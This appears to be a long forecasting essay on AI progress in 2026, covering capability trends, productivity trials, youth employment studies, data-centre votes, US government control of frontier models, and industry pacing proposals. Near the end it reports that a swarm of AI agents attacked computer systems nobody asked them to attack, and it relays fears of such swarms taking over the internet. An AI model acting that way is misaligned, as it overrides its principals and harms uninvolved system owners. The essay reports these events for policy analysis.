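Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires 4.4 doublings. The table combines METR's recent doubling time with the effects calculated from the model.

| If growth in computing power halves now | Doubling time | From eight hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, for comparison | 3.6 months | 16 months |
| Algorithms keep their old pace | 4.8 months | 21 months |
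| Algorithms slow, but research staff keeps growing | 6.5 months | 29 months |
| Algorithms slow as much as computing power | 7.2 months | 32 months |

The delay in the most pessimistic row is 16 months. That would matter a great deal to someone planning a training run or drafting a law, but horizons would still grow more than threefold a year, about as fast as they did before 2024.

The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. Suppose the growth rate halves a year from now instead of today. By then, 3.3 of the 4.4 doublings needed for month-long tasks will have happened. The rest will take another seven or eight months, so month-long tasks will arrive only four months late. Tasks of about four working years, which are ten doublings from today, would arrive two years late. A slowdown may therefore hardly change a forecast for next December, even if it would make one for 2032 badly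 wrong.

A slowdown would still change the answers to some year-ahead questions. In November 2026, leading models could handle tasks a working week long, and tasks a working month long are 2.1 doublings beyond that. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI will reach a working month in the middle of 2027. If doublings take twice as long, it will reach that length early in 2028, and a forecast that it would do so by the end of 2027 will be wrong by a couple of months.

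If companies slowed down deliberately, part of the lost progress could return almost as soon as the limit was lifted. Under some proposals for pacing development, companies would stop training stronger models but could keep buying chips. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, about four times as much would be available at the end of an 18-month halt as at the start. By the estimate of γ above, using all of it for one larger training run would nearly double the time horizon, even without new algorithms. A forecast that extended the flat trend from the halt would therefore be too low.

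### What would continue without better models

AI systems would keep getting more useful for a while even if nobody trained a stronger model. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company with more capacity can run more agents on a problem, give each one more time, and keep the best result. Returns diminish, but OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Millennium problems shows what a company can do with one model and a large budget.

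Models also seem to have a lot of unused ability. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with records of actual work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the observed ones for OpenAI (about five doublings) and 41 times as long for Google. Better tools, clearer instructions and tidier company data could close some of that gap. Naam would say that much of it reflects real weaknesses in the models, which only better models can fix. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

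Prices for a given level of ability would probably keep falling. Epoch AI estimated earlier that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices are dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. At ninefold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $11 in a year and a little over $1 in two. Even if slower research cut the rate to threefold a year, the task would cost about $11 after two years.

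A slowdown in scaling could push the price of the newest models up or down, depending on its cause. When chips are scarce, developers can raise prices or ration use, and they have done the latter. In 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits sooner at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as demand for its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Slower growth in chip supply would make such shortages worse. If instead more computing power stopped producing better models, some of the chips now used for training could serve customers, which would ease the shortage.

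People and firms would continue to adopt existing models for years. In the earlier example of clerical work, the saving would double if adopters' share of the hours rose from 25% to 50%, even with the same models. Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled in Stewart's figures, and Stanford HAI estimates that the value American consumers get from generative AI rose from $112 billion to $172 billion a year by early 2026. Most people and firms haven't made full use of the models of a year ago. A few would hold back if they heard that progress had stalled, but others might buy sooner because they would have less reason to wait for the next version.

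Investment would react much faster than adoption, because investors pay for expected growth. Suppose a company builds enough capacity for demand to triple, but demand only doubles. Its customers use twice as much AI as before, but a third of its capacity is idle. It has good reason to cancel the next data centre, and so do its competitors. Less construction would mean fewer chips for experiments two or three years later, so a temporary disappointment could cause a lasting slowdown. The chips already in place would remain, and a company that bought them cheaply from a bankrupt owner could offer lower prices.

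A slowdown would affect jobs through both automation and investment, on different timescales. Pressure on the most exposed occupations would continue, because employers could keep replacing or reorganising work with the tools they already have. Occupations that depend on abilities AI still lacks would get more time. But the AI100 panel believes that investment in AI infrastructure is supporting parts of the US economy. If that investment fell quickly, builders, electricians and equipment makers could lose work within months, and a forecaster looking only at automation would miss those losses. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

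A slowdown would give lawmakers less reason to hurry over rules for systems much stronger than today's. Most of the issues they face would remain, including deepfakes, data centres and the use of AI in hiring, because existing models and facilities are enough to cause problems.

Some dangers would even spread further. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, so if the leading companies stopped improving, anyone could soon download models about as capable as theirs. Open-weight developers might take longer than that without stronger models to learn from. But people could keep using the open-weight models they already have. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one of these, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes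 that hadn't yet reached users.

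## From capability to work and the economy

Even if forecasters knew exactly how good next December's models would be, they would still have to guess the effects on jobs and output. In the clerical example, better models raise every number in the calculation, but how much depends on employers, staff and customers, and test scores give little information about any of these groups.

### From a test score to a saving

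GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations by OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. This is fast progress, but if a job consists of three such tasks and success on each is independent of the others, the agent gets the whole job right only 38% of the time. The employer doesn't know beforehand which runs will fail, so someone has to check them all.

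Suppose an agent tries a task first, a clerk checks the result, and the clerk redoes the task by hand if the agent got it wrong. The average cost is then:

cost = a + w × c + (1 − p) × w × h

- a is the price of running the agent.
- w is the clerk's hourly wage.
- c is the time it takes to check the result, in hours.
- p is the agent's chance of success.
- h is the time the task takes by hand, in hours.

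The table uses invented figures for a one-hour task and a wage of $40, so the task costs $40 by hand.

| Chance of success | Time to check | Price of the run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 15 minutes | $2 | $23 |
| 73% | 45 minutes | $2 | $43 |
| 73% | 45 minutes | Free | $41 |
| 90% | 45 minutes | $2 | $36 |

The same agent saves over 40% of the cost in one office and loses money in another. Where checking is slow, even a free AI doesn't save money at the lower success rate, and a much better model saves only a tenth of the cost. The formula also assumes that the clerk catches every mistake, but a wrong policy number that reaches a customer could easily cost more than the hour of work saved.

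The price of running an AI agent matters more for long tasks. For ordinary office work, few employers could justify the cost of using agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do.

Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up the whole job. Dubach points out that requirements, review and testing still slow software teams down. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a feature, and AI makes that part five times as fast, the feature still takes 76% as long as before. Instant coding would only bring this down to 70%. More code can also mean a longer queue for review. Dubach notes that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability.

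### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster who had only the index would have expected them to be about equally useful.

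A model that averages 82% can save less than 82% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the faults, which can take longer than starting again. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so an employer can't easily hand the checking to AI. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Not all the results were poor, since two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI's research also requires more judgment than a lot of office work does. But its staff study AI for a living, so unfamiliarity with the technology probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

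### METR's trials with software developers

METR measured time directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Domenic, one of the participants, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% longer.

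The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have expected to take 1 hour 31 minutes and believed afterwards that they had taken 1 hour 36 minutes, when they had actually taken about 2 hours 23 minutes. Even experienced developers thought AI had sped up work they had just done, when it had slowed them down. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which workers or firms estimate their own gains.

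The slowdown finding is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer models. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Some people reported that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

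The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks their refusal to take part probably made the measured speed-up too small. The measured speed-up is also too small if developers take part but withhold tasks where AI would help. Suppose AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, for a true saving of 25%. If a developer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial measures a saving of only 14%.

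*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. These figures have the same selection problem. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so forecasters will find the best method of measuring its effect harder to use even as their need for it grows.

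### From users to output

Counting users greatly overstates how much work AI does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. About 24% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and one in nine used it every workday. Yet workers used it in only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If it made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%.

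Use has grown a lot since then, and adoption among US workers has approached 50%. If the share of hours doubled too, the upper estimate would be 7% of hours and a productivity gain of just under 2%. But assisted hours are a poor measure of the work agents do, because a person can start an agent, spend the next hour on something else and come back to finished work.

Adoption also varies widely by industry. In Canada, professional services, education, finance and real estate employ a quarter of the workforce but account for half of all generative AI users, according to the Business Council of Alberta. Only 5% of hospitality workers and 9% of retail workers reported using it.

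Many firms use AI but have not yet seen productivity gains from it. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms between late February and early April 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The share ranged from 64% of those with under 50 employees to 83% of those with 1,000 or more. By their own estimates, 31% of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all firms with at least 20 employees.

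Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge now is using AI to improve how firms are organised and perform, more than getting them to adopt it. Most French firms use AI mainly in support functions, where they can add it without redesigning the business. Larger savings require bigger changes to how the business works. For example, if an insurer's clerks draft letters in minutes but a manager approves them once a week, customers wait almost as long as before. The firms expect greater gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

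Economic statistics can miss some of the gains. If the insurer answers letters in a day rather than a week and charges the same premium, its measured output may not change. Reorganisation can even lower measured productivity at first. A firm that moves five of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning procedures sells less for a while, and the statistics mostly don't count the new procedures as output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and the rise that follows it the productivity J-curve.

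AI's effects on work may be further along in programming than in other fields. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, found signs that employment in computer programming had fallen over two years in both the United States and France while value added was rising, which means more measured output per worker. The decline in employment seemed to affect mostly young people entering the industry.

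### Young workers in the United States

The best-known study of AI's effect on young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. It covers firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models, and divides them into five groups.

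Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring rather than more departures. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

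The 19% is a relative gap between more and less exposed jobs, and such a gap can arise without anyone losing work. The two most exposed groups of jobs made up about 57% of this age group's employment in 2022. If five in every 100 young workers had taken a less exposed job instead, with nobody out of work, employment would have fallen by 9% in the exposed jobs and risen by 12% in the others, leaving the exposed jobs down 18% relative to the others. The age group's actual employment fell by about 2% while every older group's grew, so young workers lost ground overall, but by much less than 19%.

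The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, at firms in the data since 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
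| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both the original gap and no gap. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret because AI may affect graduates' jobs by doing what people learn at university. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes.

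Remote work is a popular alternative explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research finding that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work removes less than three of the 18 points.

Some more specific evidence points to AI as a cause. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and it didn't show the same pattern where they use Claude to complement their work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use in the same analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with a fall of about ten points in young workers' employment. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

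Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) finds a similar pattern in government records. It compares industries within states and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But hiring fell immediately, when few employers could have reorganised work around a new chatbot. Some may have hired less because they anticipated AI's effects, and it's also quite possible that part of the fall had another cause.

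Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, which may differ from what employers use it for. Using résumés of 65 million workers, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, instead looked at firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. They too found that fewer people were entering junior roles. This is a closer measure of actual use, but early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring regardless of AI.

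### France and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

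A 28% fall in hiring doesn't imply a 28% fall in employment, because departures can fall too. A firm with 100 young employees might normally hire 25 a year and lose 25. If both numbers fall by 28%, to 18, the firm still has 100 young employees. Something like this seems to have happened in France, where contract terminations also fell. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively wasn't significantly different from employment at other firms. It was harder for people to find a first job, but those who already had jobs were fairly safe.

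Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada reported in January 2026 that employment had grown since November 2022 regardless of how exposed occupations were to AI. This is partly consistent with the American study, because the ADP data also show employment across all ages growing by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Mehdi and Frenette's headline result covers the whole workforce, while the American gap appears among 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

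Canada's youth job market is nevertheless weak, for reasons that seem to have little to do with AI. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that the weakness was greatest among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Many teenagers work in shops and restaurants, where few people use AI. Weak hiring accounted for more than 89% of the recent rise in unemployment. TD Economics finds that employment and output growth are falling together both in industries exposed to AI and in those that aren't, which looks like an ordinary economic slowdown. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that employment growth was also weaker for people without a degree. One would expect the opposite if AI were mainly hurting graduates' jobs.

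A second Statistics Canada study, in November, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada did find that people in occupations highly exposed to AI had become less likely to find work than people in less exposed ones, while both groups lost or left jobs at similar rates. But it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

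Much of the apparent disagreement between countries therefore comes from what researchers chose to compare. The American study measures employment among people aged 22 to 25, while the French one measures permanent hires among those aged 21 to 29. Mehdi and Frenette's young group covers ages 15 to 29, including teenagers with summer jobs. ADP's records also over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find larger gaps in those records than in national surveys.

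Trends that began before generative AI complicate all of these studies. In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) found small, statistically insignificant effects on young workers in Norway. They then repeated part of the analysis as if generative AI had arrived earlier than it did, and got larger effects for most age groups. Generative AI could not have caused effects before it existed, so at least part of what the method measures must have another cause.

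AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations in the United States and France. It could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the decline. A forecaster can still extend the American trend without knowing the cause. The American gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and at the same pace it would reach about 23% by mid-2027. Canadian employment data could easily show no such trend.

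### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use those products, and diffusion, in which organisations, rules and habits change around the technology. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the later stages.

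Electricity is their main example. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the same layout, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained staff. That took about 40 years, and a better motor in 1900 wouldn't have removed most of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to demand evidence from real patients, and collecting that evidence takes time even if the next model is much more capable.

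The usual reply is that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than nearly anyone forecast. Customers don't normally keep paying that much for something they can't use, so at least the adoption stage seems to be moving much faster than it did for electricity.

Revenue is weaker evidence about diffusion. A company can pay for thousands of subscriptions without changing how anyone works, and the French survey suggests that many have. The $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July also equals only about 0.3% of the US economy. But if it tripled every year, it would approach a tenth of today's US economy within three years. Customers probably couldn't spend that much without reorganising a great deal of work, so continued growth at this pace would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

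Patel argued in late 2025 that people use slow diffusion to excuse what the models can't do. An AI that could work like a good employee would be easier to hire than a person, since it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and the employer could copy it once it had learned the job. Firms already hire people all the time, despite the risk and expense. In his view, AI companies earn far less than the tens of trillions of dollars paid to knowledge workers because their models can't yet do those workers' jobs.

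Epoch AI's trial favours Patel's explanation. Its staff had no regulator to satisfy and plenty of experience with models, and the output still fell short. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation fits hospitals better, because tools there take years to get approved. Which explanation is right affects a year-ahead forecast. If organisations are the bottleneck, next year's effects will come mostly from models that already exist. But if the bottleneck is missing abilities, a model that gains them could spread within months.

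### Impressive models and useful ones

Patel also said in late 2025 that models were becoming impressive at the rate predicted by people who expected advanced AI soon, but useful at the rate predicted by people who expected it much later. He has since moved his own forecast much earlier, and we can now test his remark against another year of evidence.

The first half has held up well. AI solved a Millennium problem, and the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grew about eightfold in the 11 months in which the American employment gap widened from 15% to 19%. The gap had widened slightly faster, on average, between ChatGPT's release and July 2025. If AI's usefulness to employers had risen in step with task length, and AI had replaced young workers in proportion, the gap should have widened much faster. Broad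 measures of employment and output are also still close to what the more cautious forecasters expected.

Revenue contradicts the second half of that claim. Anthropic's revenue was well above what even *AI 2027* had predicted for the largest AI company in September 2026, so judging by what customers will pay, models became useful sooner than that short timeline predicted. AI research may be another exception, since METR judged that AI was the main reason progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

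The evidence on ordinary software work conflicts. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of, using over 20 billion tokens, and put it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But the developers in METR's first trial were mistakenly sure that AI had helped them, and nobody has successfully repeated that trial with models this capable.

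The lag that Patel described may also end abruptly. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the job 11% of the time. That rises to 35% at 90% per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. The early gains make for good demonstrations but leave a person doing most of the work, while the later ones can make the agent worth using within a model generation or two. Someone who assumed that usefulness would always trail capability by the same number of years would miss that change, even if they forecast the models accurately.

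## Public opinion, government action and the influence of forecasts themselves

If AI's usefulness at work jumped within a model generation or two, voters and governments would respond, and their responses are harder to extrapolate than model quality. One reason is that there is less data: METR has tested more than two dozen AI systems, but Americans have held only two federal general elections since ChatGPT's release. Political decisions also often rest with a few people. A president can reverse a policy overnight, whereas thousands of engineers and experiments contribute to a new model, so good and bad luck partly average out. A single event, such as an election, can also change laws, construction plans and share prices at the same time.

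Opinion polls are more frequent than elections, but they're an unreliable measure of public concern about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two polls from October 2026. When The New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Sampling error is also large relative to such small percentages. If five people in a sample of 1,000 name AI, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so concern could double within a year without the poll clearly showing it.

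Few people rank AI as their top issue, but many worry about it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Forecasters therefore have to predict what might turn that worry into votes, as plans for nearby data centres did in many towns in 2026.

### Data centres and the midterm elections

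In autumn 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to data centres would take the United States "by storm" and sway certain midterm or governors' races in 2026. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) graded this as partly right after critics of data centres had won primaries, but before the November vote.

The first half of the prediction came true. In *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), Bonatesta reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3. They approved 27 measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), voters were worried about electricity, water, land and noise. In Ohio,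 which held 21 of the contests, 71% of people in an October poll wanted a temporary ban on new data centres.

The second half is hard to grade even now. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, had called his opponent "the face of data centers". But Democrats also took seats in Kansas and South Carolina that year, and campaigns tied data centres to electricity bills and corruption, so nobody can say how Brown would have done without the issue. People could have agreed on whether a less interesting claim, such as "Voters will approve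 most local measures to restrict data centres", came true.

Expectations about campaign money were less accurate. The super PAC Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and looked likely to "bulldoze through the midterms", as Hashim and Irwin (2026) put it in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and it then lost the only competitive race it entered. Observers knew the size of the fund a year ahead but couldn't know how voters would feel about its cause.

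The 40 wins in 41 contests do not establish that the next restriction has a 98% chance of passing. The votes took place on one day, half of them in one state, so they are much less informative than 41 independent results. Opponents are also more likely to force a vote where they expect to win. A town that badly needs the tax revenue could easily decide differently.

The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity, according to Hashim. Within days, technology shares fell on fears of slower construction (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*), and strict federal AI laws became more likely. Someone who had forecast construction, share prices and legislation separately, but assumed a close election each time, would have been wrong about all three for the same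 reason.

### Government control of frontier models

At the end of 2025, the Trump administration was trying to prevent AI regulation. It had just issued an executive order to fight state AI laws through lawsuits and pressure on funding. A forecaster who expected that policy to continue would have predicted that the federal government would leave frontier models largely alone.

The US government became closely involved in the release of advanced AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to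 foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

Policy shifted again in September. In the middle of the month, the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent legislation, and President Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Two weeks later, he signed a safety agreement with six of the companies. A policy forecast based on his statements would have depended on the week it was made.

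The table gives rough probabilities that a careful forecaster might have chosen in December 2025. They are judgements based on earlier elections and what people knew about the administration, and hindsight has probably raised some of them.

| Claim about 2026 | Sensible probability in December 2025 | Outcome by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters back limits in most local votes on data centres | 75% to 90% | Yes |
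| Democrats win the House of Representatives | 70% to 80% | Yes |
| Democrats win both houses | 20% to 35% | Yes |
| An executive order sets up government access to models before release | 10% to 25% | Yes |
| The government forces a US developer to withdraw a released model | 1% to 5% | Yes |
| It uses export controls to do so | Under 1% | Yes |
| A member of Congress proposes mandatory approval before release | 80% to 95% | Yes |
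| Such a proposal becomes law | 1% to 3% | No |

The elections were the easiest part to forecast, because the president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022 and the Republicans had only a small majority. The Senate was harder, since Democrats needed a net gain of four seats. The size of the victory surprised almost everyone.

A forecaster also had some reason to expect the executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release, so the order extended an existing practice. The main doubt was whether an administration opposed to regulation would want to extend that practice.

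The forced withdrawal had no close precedent. The previous administration had issued export rules for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind them. A very well-informed forecaster might have thought of export controls as a way to keep weights from leaving the country, but it would have been much harder to imagine the government using them to take a commercial product off the market.

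Forecasters could reasonably give that particular event a low probability, but not drastic intervention of any kind. Suppose a forecaster lists 30 unprecedented things the government might do to AI companies and gives each a 2% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Asking "Will the government restrict the release of a US frontier model by any legal means?" would have been more useful than guessing the method.

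Once the models had been withdrawn, their return was fairly predictable, because the administration wanted American companies to lead in AI and Anthropic had strong reasons to settle the matter quickly. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days. A forecaster asked in December 2025 whether Anthropic's most advanced released models would be available a year later could have correctly answered yes without foreseeing the withdrawal. Questions about a single date are badly suited to short crises, even ones that change how companies behave afterwards.

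Forecasts about AI legislation need to specify whether they mean a bill's introduction or its passage. One member of Congress can introduce a bill. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory evaluation before deployment. Passing a bill usually takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released.

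Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in the first months of 2027. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they'll need four Republicans as well as Trump's signature. Suppose a forecaster gives the House a 90% chance of passing such a bill, the Senate an 80% chance if the House does, and Trump a 70% chance of signing it if both do. The overall chance is about 50%. With estimates of 70%, 60% and 50%, it falls to 21%, even though each step still has at least an even chance. Even if a law passed quickly, it might have little effect in its first year, since most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.

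### Predictions that attract money and calls for limits

Forecasts of AI progress can change that progress, because companies raise money by predicting how valuable their technology will become. Anthropic has described a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The company can spend the money on chips and researchers, which makes the predicted progress more likely. Earlier funding can make a method succeed sooner, but only if the method can work.

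Pessimistic forecasts can have the opposite effect. Technology shares fell after the midterms, although the new Congress couldn't change any laws until it met in January. If lower share prices make data centres harder to finance, construction will slow because investors expected it to.

Predictions of rapid progress also alarm people. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Believing the prospectus could lead an investor to try to speed up development and a legislator to try to slow it down.

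In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive tried to slow AI development, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

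Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Forecasters should remember that a leading company could benefit from limits that held back its rivals, though this doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

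On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside checks and independent supervision at board level. Trump called it "morally binding". As Basu describes it, the companies would police themselves, although the text leaves room for future laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success.

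In November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Altman linked these limits to the accord's promise of shared safety standards, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The companies would first have to agree on how to measure the loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so their loss per token is lower and they would seem closer to any limit.

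In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but he rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Legislators were also responding to predictions. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own more powerful successors. No AI system can yet do that on its own.

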